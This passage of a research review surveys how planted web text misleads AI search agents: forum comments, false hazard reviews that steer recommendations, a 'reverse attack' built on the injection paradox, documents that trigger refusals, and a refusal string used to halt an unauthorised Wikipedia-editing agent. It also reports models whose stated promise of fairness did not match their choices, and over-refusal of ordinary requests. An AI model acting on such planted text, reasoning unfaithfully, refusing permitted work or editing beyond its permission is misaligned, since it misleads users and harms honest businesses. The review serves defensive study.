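Finally, Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attack makes the finished report look unusual. They compared each successfully attacked report with a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions from the same topic with each other.

The attacked reports were more similar to their clean counterparts than the clean reports were to each other. The average embedding similarity was 0.86–0.89 between attacked reports and their clean counterparts, and 0.72–0.80 between clean reports. The planted text usually changes only a sentence or two of the report.

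The baseline makes this result look stronger than it is, since reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer comparison. Still, one extra restaurant is unlikely to change the overall similarity much, and a user has no clean report to compare with.

An agent could instead check whether anyone else mentions the restaurant. In the Austin example, a Reddit comment was the only source for Sol Azteca. This check would also count against new or little-known places, which are often what people hope to find on a forum.

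### An older model and untested products

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions, but that may not help against a false recommendation. They may also be better at detecting when only one source supports a claim, though the study doesn't test this.

Newer agents also follow up on what they find. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes research in which cross-checking often diluted the effect of a single planted page. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add an entry to the results of every search. Someone who can only post comments would need to post on many different pages to come close to that.

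Zhang and colleagues could only examine which pages commercial agents cited, because attacking those agents would have required posting false content on the live web. User-generated pages made up 623 of the 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of the 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 versions of the question, while OpenAI's agent never cited the same user-generated page for more than one question on a topic.

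This suggests that Gemini's agent is more exposed, but citations show only part of what an agent reads. OpenAI's agent may have used forum threads in its report without citing them.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a separate audit, also found that OpenAI's models rarely cite Reddit. Only 18 of 4,932 citations by GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were to Reddit, which is again 0.4%. The match is partly a coincidence, because this audit counted only Reddit and used different models and questions. Those models cited some sites, including those of tax and health authorities, much more often.

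Even the most cited website can have a small share of citations, so these low figures don't necessarily conflict with an industry analysis, mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, that found Reddit to be the most cited website across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. According to *Synthetic Sources?*, the 25 websites that ChatGPT cited most together received only about 30% of its citations.

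A thread that keeps appearing in one agent's results may also be rare in another's. All three open agents relied on Google's results, but *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's search ranks pages in a different order from Google or Bing.

Other researchers have since tested commercial AI search on the live web in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They invented ten harmless topics and posted about each on YouTube and two Chinese platforms, Sohu and CSDN. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% repeated an identifying detail from them.

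So planted content can reach commercial products, but this test was easier than adding a comment to an existing thread. The researchers published whole posts about names they had made up, so few or no other pages competed with them. Success may also have varied a lot between services. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, apparently describing the same test, reports that four tools for the English-language web cited one invented concept within a week, but attempts with other topics mostly failed.

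Zhang and colleagues measured only promotion. A rival of a real Austin restaurant could post that the restaurant had given people food poisoning, and an agent might repeat that in its report. Their results don't show how often this would work, since a model might be less likely to repeat an accusation than a tip, or more likely to include it because it's a warning.

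## False safety warnings posted as reviews

A false accusation can be as profitable as a false tip if it drives customers from one business to another. Zendel and colleagues found that when a few reviews falsely described the honest businesses on a page as dangerous, most of the models tested usually recommended the attacker's business instead. The reviews contained only planted claims, with no instructions to the model.

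### An invented business on a page of reviews

The test used 500 requests for a recommendation, 50 for each of ten travel services, such as taxi drivers, surf schools and wineries. With each request, the model received one page of listings and reviews. The researchers had planted a quarter of the reviews to recommend LocalGems, a provider that doesn't exist. An attack succeeded if the model named LocalGems as its main or only choice. Because the page always reached the model, the success rates apply only to cases where the model receives the planted reviews.

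To find out what changed the answer, the researchers also tried other text in the same positions and the same number of reviews.

| What the researchers planted | Answers that recommended LocalGems |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | 66.0% |
| A false hazard at the competitors | 60.4% |
| A complaint of unethical conduct by the competitors | 8.2% |
| Praise for LocalGems | 6.8% |
| Nothing | 0.7% |

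Models almost never chose LocalGems on the unaltered page, and praising it helped only a little. Complaints about its competitors' ethics worked no better than praise. So neither extra attention nor criticism of a rival explains the 60.4%, and the 52-point gap between hazard warnings and complaints must come from the content of the reviews. Hazard warnings worked better than complaints in all ten services. The small difference between 8.2% and 6.8% isn't meaningful, because the instructions and complaints were tested on four of the six models and the praise on only three.

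Zendel and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits the models' training to avoid harm, but the results by model only partly support this. The results also cover two other kinds of planted review, one with a false endorsement from an institution and one comparing LocalGems with a competitor on details such as price and expertise.

| Model | False hazard | Detailed comparison | False endorsement |
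|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

On four of the six models, a detailed comparison that mentioned no hazard worked best. An attacker therefore doesn't need to invent a hazard, and some of the advantage hazard claims have over complaints may come from being specific and relevant to the choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence for the safety explanation, because it resisted the other two kinds of claim but hazard claims still worked in more than a fifth of cases.

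After reading a false safety warning, the models mostly ruled out the honest businesses, which left LocalGems. This happened in 97–99% of successful attacks on four models and 70–75% on the other two. After reading a detailed comparison, the models usually kept every business as an option and ranked LocalGems first. Another model judged why each answer chose LocalGems. A human who checked 100 answers agreed with that model less closely on the reasons than on whether the attack had succeeded.

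### Planted claims compared with planted instructions

In this test, planted instructions did slightly better than false hazards. Two other 2026 studies found that claims did much better than instructions.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants and tour operators. They altered one page, kept all the other sources the same, and measured how far a chosen business rose. A score of 0 means it didn't move, and 1 means it rose to first place from the bottom of the list or from outside it. In visible text, claims averaged 0.958 and instructions 0.208. On Sonnet 5 alone, claims averaged 0.917 and instructions 0.042. Each average covers only 12 trials for the two models together and six for Sonnet 5. Each trial counted the best of up to 20 attempts, so the scores describe a persistent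 attacker better than a single comment.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid either false evidence or an instruction in the same parts of a page's code. On Gemini 3 Flash, the false evidence worked in eight of 44 cases (18.2%) and the instruction worked in one (2.3%). Neither worked on eight of the other 12 models.

The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Some models have learned better than others to ignore instructions in web pages, but that training doesn't teach them to doubt a customer who describes a bad experience. As models get better at resisting instructions, claims should become relatively more useful to attackers, even if the claims themselves don't become more persuasive.

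### Why injection detectors miss them

Zendel and colleagues also ran the planted text through two injection detectors, an open one from ProtectAI and a commercial one called Lakera Guard. They multiplied each attack's success rate by its pass rate, the share of the planted texts that the detector let through. For Lakera Guard, this gives:

False hazards: 0.604 × 0.78 = 0.471, or 47.1%  
Planted instructions: 0.660 × 0.16 = 0.106, or 10.6%

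| Text | Passed ProtectAI | Success behind ProtectAI | Passed Lakera Guard | Success behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hazard | 100% | 60.4% | 78% | 47.1% |
| Planted instruction | 54% | 35.7% | 16% | 10.6% |
| Complaint of misconduct | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Genuine review | 100% | | 92% | |

So behind a detector, false hazards did 1.7 to 4.4 times as well as instructions, although they did slightly worse without one.

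The multiplication treats each attack as a single text that the detector either blocks or lets through, but a real page can hold several planted reviews. If Lakera Guard removed 22% of the false warnings, the attack might work almost as well as before. Similarly, if eight instructions each had an independent 16% chance of passing, at least one would get through about 75% of the time. Nobody tested whether one would be enough, but the true gap between the two attacks could be smaller than the table shows.

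A detector of this kind is trained to separate injections from harmless text, mostly on examples that contain commands. A false warning is addressed to other travellers and reads like testimony. Someone who was hurt could honestly write the same sentence, so a detector can't learn to tell the two apart from the text alone, without information about the business or the reviewer. The detector's score doesn't reveal the problem either, since Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that three released detectors rated the attacks they missed as safe with near-certainty.

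Making the detector stricter would also remove honest reviews. On a page with 90 genuine reviews and 30 false warnings, Lakera Guard would flag about seven of each at its measured rates. An owner who deleted everything it flagged would lose those seven genuine reviews and still have about 23 false warnings on the page.

The sample code in ProtectAI's documentation for its detector, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, cuts off any text after 512 tokens. A developer who uses this code has to split a long review page into pieces, or the detector will process only the beginning.

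### Browser agents and search

To test commercial products, Zendel and colleagues put a page about fictitious operators on a website they controlled. They asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

| Agent | False hazard | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
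| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

Comet, which had followed a planted instruction in Brave's 2025 test, did not follow this one at all but still treated the false hazard as real in 12 of 20 trials. Both attacks worked on Brave's own assistant in every trial. For Codex, the difference between four successes and none could be due to chance. All the trials used one page, so they show that the attack can work on these products but give little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. The researchers notified the vendors, who may have changed the products since.

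The researchers also tested the attack when a retriever had to find the page first. They built collections of nine or ten review pages for taxi drivers and jeep tours. Most of the reviews were genuine, but two pages in each collection contained false warnings. One retriever, BM25, ranked pages by the words they shared with the question, and the other compared embeddings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered from the retrieved pages.

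| Retriever | Pages retrieved | Exposure | Conditional rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 59% | 61.8% | 30% |
| | 3 | 89% | 66.0% | 57% |
| | 5 | 98% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Embeddings | 1 | 1% | too few cases | 1% |
| | 3 | 5% | 20.0% | 1% |
| | 5 | 70% | 49.0% | 31% |

The columns don't multiply exactly because each figure is an average over the two services. Exposure varied far more than the conditional rate, so the attack's success depended largely on the retriever. This doesn't make embedding search safe in general, because its exposure rose from 5% to 70% when it retrieved five pages instead of three, and another collection of pages could produce a different ranking.

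The conditional rates are also lower than the 98% that the same model reached when it received the planted page directly, probably partly because the other retrieved pages contained only genuine reviews. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the model most easily swayed by false hazards, so a more resistant model should be misled less often at the same exposure.

### How many reviews the attack needs

In the main test, the attacker wrote a quarter of the page, which would be hard to do on a popular listing. The researchers therefore made a page of 120 jeep-tour reviews and varied the number of false warnings. Four warnings succeeded in 74% of answers, and 32 warnings succeeded in 78%.

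This result comes from one service and two models, with 50 answers for each number of warnings. With so few answers, a real difference of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate also had little room to rise, at 92–100% throughout. Grok 4.3's rate had more room to change, and was 52% with four warnings and 64% with 32. Even so, a small group or one person with a few accounts could carry out an attack that needs only about 3% of the reviews.

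Fake upvotes changed the success rate of false hazard warnings by at most 3.4 points on the three models tested, so an attacker gains little from buying upvotes. Moving the warnings from the top of the page to the middle or bottom lowered the success rate by at most 9.8 points.

### Invented products and a single altered page

In March 2026, a Chinese television programme on consumer rights invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread false expert reviews and customer testimonials about it online. Several commercial chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, according to Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

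In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten search results for each of 225 products and services, replaced the main brand on selected pages with an invented one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. When they altered only the first result, the two most susceptible models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases. Rates were only 1–4% when the altered page was lower in the results.

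User-generated content held that first position in at least 52.4% of the searches, though it made up only 23.2% of all results. But a commenter can't replace a brand throughout someone else's article, so the 27% is a better guide to what someone who writes a forum post or blog could achieve. Adding a paragraph to a page is closer to what a commenter does, and on average it was the weakest of the three methods Luo and Chen tried.

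With the first three results altered, the average success rate was 81.7% for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers. The rate was lower where models already had information about the leading brands. The travel services in the false-hazard study are mostly local businesses that models have little information about, so that study's high success rates may not apply to well-known products.

Results for individual models also differ between the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of Luo and Chen's cases, but the attacks by Chen and colleagues never succeeded against it. Chen and colleagues asked about health, finance, law and consumer technology, where a model may be more careful, while many of Luo and Chen's questions were about everyday shopping. Sonnet 4.6 often recognised the false results as a possible coordinated campaign. But its caution also led it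 to reject the agent program OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases in a separate test with unaltered search results.

### The corroboration rule

Zendel and colleagues propose a standing instruction for the assistant to treat a safety warning as unverified if only a small minority of sources mention it, or if the accounts that report it closely resemble each other in wording, timing or structure. The assistant could still mention the warning, but would need independent support before ruling out a business on safety grounds.

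The researchers tested the rule on three models and three services, with 450 answers in total. For each model, the table shows how often the attack succeeded and how often the assistant ruled out an honest business.

| Model | Success without the rule | Success with the rule | Ruled out without the rule | Ruled out with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
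| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% | 99.3% | 11.3% |
| All three | 68.4% | 3.6% | 90.9% | 4.0% |

This is a large improvement for a few added sentences. The table also shows that the success rate understates the harm to honest businesses. Without the rule, the assistant ruled out an honest business in 90.9% of answers but recommended LocalGems in only 68.4%. In at least 22% of answers, then, the assistant ruled out an honest business without recommending LocalGems, which would still serve a rival who only wanted to do damage.

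With the rule, the models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers. The judge checked the models' reasoning, which people may never see, so it is unclear how often the false warning reached users. A customer who reads about unverified reports of injuries may well book elsewhere.

#### Attackers who know the rule

The tests included only attackers who ignored the rule. An attacker who knew about it could avoid safety claims and post false endorsements or detailed comparisons instead, which the rule doesn't cover. On five of the six models, these worked about as well as false safety warnings, or better.

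An attacker could also make a false warning look corroborated. The test doesn't show which part of the rule stopped the attack. In the main setup, the false warnings made up a quarter of the page, arguably more than a small minority, but they all had the same structure and promoted the same business. If the models mainly noticed these similarities, more varied reviews might mislead them.

Other studies suggest that apparent support does help an attacker. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three different false sources, the attack succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. Repeating the same source made little difference.

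Bi and colleagues gave ten models false claims about invented brands with three levels of apparent evidence, from a bare assertion to a page with support such as certificates and ratings. Even with a prompt that urged caution, the endorsement rate rose from 28.6% at the lowest level to 38.6% at the highest. The models looked for independent evidence in about 17% of runs at every level. With the same prompt, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those in the false-hazard study, rose from 17.2% to 33.3%.

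A request for caution can backfire. When Luo and Chen told models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and give weight to agreement between sources, the rate of false recommendations rose by 10.5 points on average, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the instruction made models consider a name they would otherwise have passed over. Another possible reason is that three of the ten pages named the invented brand, so a model looking for agreement would have found it. The corroboration rule is more specific because it tells the assistant to check whether the sources are independent, but independence is hard to judge from the text of a page.

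#### True warnings have to wait

The rule can't distinguish a false warning from a true one that nobody else has reported. Suppose Otterbank Cycles fits a customer's brakes badly, and she posts a warning the same evening. Hers is the only such report among 80 good reviews, so the assistant keeps recommending the shop until someone else reports a similar problem. The more good reviews a business has, the more warnings it takes before they stop being a small minority, even if those reviews predate the danger.

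Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but didn't measure it. The closest available figure comes from a stricter filter that Luo and Chen tested on product recommendations. It accepted a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages mentioned it. The filter caught the invented brand in 90% of cases but also discarded 52–73% of legitimate recommendations, depending on the model. The corroboration rule still lets the assistant mention a lone warning. Many customers of a scuba centre would want to hear about even one report, because a fault could kill someone. But an assistant that passes on every such report will also pass on false ones to people deciding whether to book.

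## When a planted instruction makes the assistant distrust its source

An assistant can become biased against a business without believing any accusation about it. In Paeng's earbud experiment, this happened to two Claude models after they read an instruction to recommend the business's product. Paeng calls this effect the injection paradox. The experiment is the closest evidence on whether one comment can make an assistant distrust a whole website, but it used product documents, not comments. No published study appears to have tested the effect directly on a website.

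### The earbud experiment

Paeng gave each model the same 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, most of them blog reviews, asked it to recommend two products, and counted how often the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3 was one of them. Edifier is not a well-known brand, and without the documents, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended the product in 100 trials each. When they did recommend it, the reason must have been something in the documents.

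Four of the documents were about Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them, a blog review. One version included, in three places, an instruction to recommend the product, which made the review about 10% longer. A second, persuasive version had no instruction but exaggerated the reviewer's feelings and expertise. A third version combined both methods, added a clickbait opening and tripled the review's length.

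| Model | Trials per version | Original review | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

With the instruction alone, Opus recommended Edifier in 4 trials, down from 27, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet's drop from 13 to 4 is weaker evidence, particularly since Paeng made many comparisons. Haiku barely changed, and GPT-4o mini recommended Edifier more than twice as often. Three GPT-5 models also recommended it more often when Paeng combined the instruction with a longer review.

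The fall to 0%, the paper's most striking figure, comes from the combined version, so it doesn't measure the effect of the instruction alone. The extra length probably didn't cause the fall. When Paeng replaced the review with a much longer text made from two other Edifier reviews, the rate rose slightly on both Opus and Sonnet.

No Claude model refused to answer. Opus and Sonnet recommended other products, mostly from Apple, Samsung and Sony, so a user would have seen an ordinary recommendation. Paeng had asked for a ranking in a fixed format, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning the instruction.

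Paeng attributes the effect to safety training, but Haiku comes from the same company and didn't show it. The study is a workshop paper by one researcher and covers one type of product in one language. The models also received all 40 documents directly, without a search engine that might have left out the altered one.

### What happened to the untouched documents

A model that ignored the altered review would still have had three other documents about Edifier. To find out how much those three contributed, Paeng replaced the altered review with a review of a Sennheiser product, which neither Opus nor Sonnet ever ranked in its top two.

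| The fourth Edifier document | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present, original text | 54% | 26% |
| Removed | 28% | 8% |
| Present, instruction only | 8% | 8% |
| Present, combined version | 0% | 2% |

Opus still chose Edifier in 28% of trials when it had only the three untouched documents, but never did when the combined version of the review was added. If Opus had merely ignored that review, its rate should have stayed near 28%. The altered review therefore also cancelled the other three documents' effect on how often Opus recommended Edifier.

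Paeng compares the removal test only with the combined version. The instruction alone had an effect in the same direction on Opus, which recommended Edifier in 4 trials with the instruction present and 14 with the review removed. On Sonnet, both versions gave 8%, and the further drop to 2% is a difference of three trials. The effect on untouched documents is therefore clear only in Opus.

Paeng suggests that the model trusts the whole brand less. But Opus may have trusted the three documents and still avoided the product because the planted instruction was to recommend it. Paeng acknowledges that a reaction to certain keywords could produce the same results.

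These explanations lead to different predictions about comments. Suppose a visitor to the local news site posts an instruction to recommend Otterbank Cycles. The bicycle shop suffers if the model avoids whatever the instruction promotes, while the news site suffers if the model distrusts the source of the text. The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations because the instruction always promoted the brand that the altered document was about.

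The experiment shows that a business can suffer for text it doesn't control, since the altered review was on a blog, not Edifier's own website. Paeng didn't measure whether the models also trusted the blog less.

### Whether distrust spreads to other sources

Paeng also tested whether the instruction made the models distrust everything they had read. This time the altered document was about Apple's AirPods. A model that distrusted all 40 documents should have stopped recommending Edifier, since it had little other reason to recommend it. Edifier's rate stayed at 14% on Haiku, rose from 26% to 30% on Sonnet and fell from 54% to 46% on Opus. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

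This makes a complete loss of trust unlikely, but Opus could have become moderately more suspicious without the test detecting it. With 50 trials per version, the result is compatible with a true fall of 20 points. A fall in AirPods recommendations could also have hidden some of the effect by leaving more room for Edifier in the top two.

The result also hints that Opus did not distrust the whole host site because of one altered post. Paeng took the blog reviews from one platform, Naver Blog, so if Opus had distrusted the platform, Edifier should have suffered along with Apple. However, it is unclear whether the models could tell that the posts shared a platform, and a platform with many independent bloggers differs from a news site with one editor.

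Better-known brands lost less. On Opus, the combined version cut the recommendation rate for AirPods from 76% to 42% and for Samsung's Galaxy earbuds from 34% to 20%, though the Galaxy drop could be chance. Sonnet recommended the Galaxy earbuds slightly more often with the combined version. Much like a local repair shop, Edifier had fewer other documents to support it and probably less coverage in the models' training data.

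A direct test would place a planted instruction in a comment on one page, then ask the assistant about other pages on the same site. It would need a version with the altered text removed, as in Paeng's experiment. It should also vary whether the instruction promotes the host site or an unrelated business, and whether the text given to the model shows that a visitor wrote the instruction.

### Warnings that didn't restore the brand

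Paeng tried several changes to the prompt, including telling the model to ignore planted instructions, which developers might hope would solve the problem. All of these tests used the instruction-only version of the review.

| Added to the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| A general warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| A warning to ignore planted instructions | 20% | 6% |
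| The same warning and a list of specifications to judge by | 34% | 6% |
| The list of specifications alone | 36% | 22% |
| An example of how to treat an altered document | 0% | 2% |
| A request to reason before answering | 6% | 0% |
| A request to check each document for instructions, then reason | 4% | 0% |

None of these restored the original rates of 54% and 26%. The list of specifications, which included battery life and price, helped most, and on Opus, adding the warning to the list brought no further improvement. But Paeng chose Edifier partly because its specifications were competitive, so the list may have favoured Edifier. Testing the same list with the original review would have shown how much of the recovery came from that advantage.

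In the document check, both models found the planted instruction every time, and in 96% of trials they wrote in their reasoning that they would judge Edifier fairly. Yet Opus recommended Edifier in only 4% of trials and Sonnet in none. When Opus reasoned about the original documents, it chose Edifier 72% of the time. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the promise of fairness clearly didn't ensure fair treatment and would have misled a user who read it.

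### How a rival could exploit the effect

A rival could use the paradox by planting a crude instruction to recommend the business it wants to harm. Paeng calls this a reverse attack. The instruction would look like the victim's own attempt at manipulation, and the victim would find nothing wrong on its own website.

A comment could harm its host site this way only if the instruction reached the model intact and the model recognised the attack and blamed the site for it. The user's question would also have to be one where distrust matters, such as which of several shops to use or which article to believe. Paeng's experiment guaranteed that the text reached the model and that the model had other products to choose, but it didn't test whether a model blames a website for a visitor's comment.

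The attacker would also need to know which assistant people use. The instruction that cut Edifier's rate by 46 points on Opus raised it by 23 points on GPT-4o mini. A rival who planted that instruction to hurt a shop whose customers used GPT-4o mini would probably have increased the shop's business.

Newer models may react differently. In tests by Caville and colleagues, planted instructions did little to make Claude Sonnet 5 promote a business. But the tests counted only the best of several attempts, so they can't show whether the instructions backfired.

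For a rival business, promoting itself with false claims seems easier and more dependable than trying to make a competitor look guilty. In the same study, the researchers moved a chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials by editing one page that the model read. The successful edits worked about 80% of the time when reused in new sessions.

A reverse attack also fails if the model doesn't detect the manipulation. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that ranked listings after reading text about an invented concept. Most models almost never mentioned manipulation. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it more often, depending on where the text appeared. For job advertisements, it did so in 30% of cases when the text came after the listings and in none when the text came before. These texts were subtler than Paeng's repeated instruction, and a model may react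 to manipulation it doesn't mention in its reasoning.

### Text that makes the assistant refuse

Some text stops the assistant from answering at all. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that contained no instructions but surrounded the subject of a harmless question with invented legal or safety risks. GPT-5.2 then refused or failed to answer between 68.5% and 94.5% of the questions across three datasets. When its search had retrieved the document, the rate was above 90% on every dataset.

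The attack also worked across models. Documents that Li and colleagues developed using a small Llama model stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions in one dataset. They argue that AI companies train their models to refuse similar things, so a document that makes one model refuse will often make another refuse. Adding documents with the correct answer didn't remove the effect.

Injection detectors helped little because there was no instruction for them to find. Asking a model to check whether the refusal was justified also helped little, because the document contained a plausible reason for refusing.

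A comment would probably be less effective than the researchers' documents, because they wrote a whole document for each question and knew the question in advance, while a commenter adds a few lines to someone else's page. Li and colleagues mention Wikipedia and Reddit as places where outsiders can add text, but they ran all their tests offline.

Harmful text can have a similar effect even if nobody wrote it to block an answer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that harmful text in retrieved passages can make models refuse harmless questions. The effect depended on the model, the subject, and the amount and arrangement of harmful text. One dangerous post could therefore make a forum thread harder for an assistant to use.

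#### The Claude test string

Claude used to have a much simpler weakness. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, included a string of characters designed to make Claude refuse, so that developers could test whether their software handled refusals properly. The string also worked when Claude read it on a web page.

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that was editing articles without permission. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent fell silent. A second attempt about a week later failed, apparently because the agent's operator had changed its code. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the string didn't work, which may refer to the second attempt.

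*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes what happened from the operator's side. It reports that the agent's session stopped whenever it fetched its own Wikipedia talk page, a discussion page that other users can edit. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, and finding the real cause took 12 hours. An AI agent is not the most reliable witness, but The Wikipedian's account supports the main point that a comment stopped the agent.

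Site owners also used the string. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog to keep Claude away. When asked about one of those pages, Claude's app paused the chat and said its safety filters had flagged it. If a visitor had planted the string on someone else's site, a user who saw that message might reasonably have concluded that the site was dangerous.

The refusals could continue after the assistant left the page. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string stayed in the conversation history, so Claude kept refusing until someone removed it or started a new conversation. Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, and the string no longer appears in the documentation. But Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after a safety filter stops a response, because the refusals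 will otherwise continue. Any comment that sets off such a filter could therefore block the user's later questions about other websites.

### When suspicion is justified

Site operators wrote most of the injections in the Common Crawl study, so an assistant that knew only that a page contained an injection would usually be right to blame the operator. That guess is less reliable on a page with a comment section, because a visitor could have posted the injection.

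Penalising a website for planted instructions can also deter its owner from planting them. If an assistant only ignored the instructions, a shop would lose nothing by trying one. Search engines penalise whole sites for link spam partly for this reason. But the penalty doesn't deter a visitor who wants to harm the site.

Paeng's removal test gives a rough limit for how far suspicion should go. Ignoring the altered review would have left Edifier at about 28% on Opus, but the instruction pushed it down to 8%. This extra penalty might make sense if Edifier had probably planted the instruction, because a company that manipulates one review may have manipulated others. A model that can't tell who wrote the instruction has much less reason to apply the penalty.

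A better response is to tell the user. In an example from *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found a rule in its stored files to always recommend a particular credit card. It told the user that the rule looked like a planted instruction, explained why, and refused to follow it. The user could then decide whether to delete the rule. The example doesn't show whether Opus judged the card fairly afterwards, and Paeng's results are a reason to check.

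Developers can also direct the suspicion at a single passage. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, built forum-style pages from Reddit threads and planted instructions in them. A small model screened each retrieved passage and dropped those that seemed to instruct an AI. Together with existing defences, this screening cut the attack success rate from 13.6% to 5.7%. The model wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for humans, like those in a guide. A stricter setting cut the rate to 2.9% but dropped 27.4% of those harmless pages.

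Dropping a passage also removes the honest text around the instruction. In this test, the instruction was in the thread that answered the user's question. Ghadamyari and Habibi found that screening barely affected how well the assistant answered, but they measured this without the attacked pages, so the figure doesn't include the loss of those threads. In Paeng's experiment, losing the review cut Edifier's rate from 54% to 28% on Opus. That is better than 8%, but a visitor could still get a useful page dropped by posting an obvious instruction under it.

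Replacing a page that was dropped because of a comment helps the user, but it does nothing for an honest site that lost its place. In a separate test, two-thirds of the candidate pages were fake. When the system chose ten pages and then filtered them, it had less than one page left per question on average and answered only 23% of questions correctly. When it filtered the candidates before choosing ten, it answered 83% correctly. Removing only the comment would protect both the site and the user, but the system would have to know where the comment begins and ends.

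## Why moderators struggle to catch it

The host site records where each comment begins and ends, so its moderators can delete a manipulative comment without losing the rest of the page, but they have to recognise it as manipulative first. In 2026, marketing aimed at AI answers became such a problem on Reddit that some volunteer moderators changed their forums' rules.

### What one supplement forum saw

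The best-documented case is r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs with roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can still discuss both in weekly megathreads, which collect posts on a subject in one place.

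"Companies are using us for AEO," the moderators wrote in the announcement that Koebler quotes. AEO, or AI-engine optimization, means placing text where AI systems are likely to pick it up. The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI in the forum, so manipulation was only part of the reason for the new rule.

The Cornell study probably didn't cause the change. Zhang and colleagues say the change came after a draft of their paper became public, but they cite only Koebler's report as evidence, and the announcement quoted there gives other reasons.

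PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) relays more of what the moderators told 404 Media. One moderator did not much mind a brand recommending its product in a comment, since that kind of marketing has always existed, but worried more about threads that an agency opens with a broad question almost every member has an opinion on. Many members reply, which the moderator believes makes assistants more likely to use the thread, and the agency then adds mentions of its client. Most of the replies in such a thread can therefore be honest, even though the agency started it to plant a few claims.

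The accounts also looked normal. Some had posted on unrelated subjects for a while before promoting anything, which marketers call warming up an account. Others belonged to real people whom a brand had paid. "A lot of it has become pattern recognition," the moderator said, adding that "the over-moderation risk is very real".

404 Media describes a thread in which a member asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others commented, the member edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

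EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a forum about business software banned promotional posts in June. The moderators of r/jewelry warned members about disguised marketing after a jewellery company advertised for a Reddit strategy manager.

These accounts are good evidence that moderators face the problem, but not of how large it is, because moderators can describe only the posts they noticed and may have misjudged some of those. The accounts also don't establish that any particular post changed an assistant's answer.

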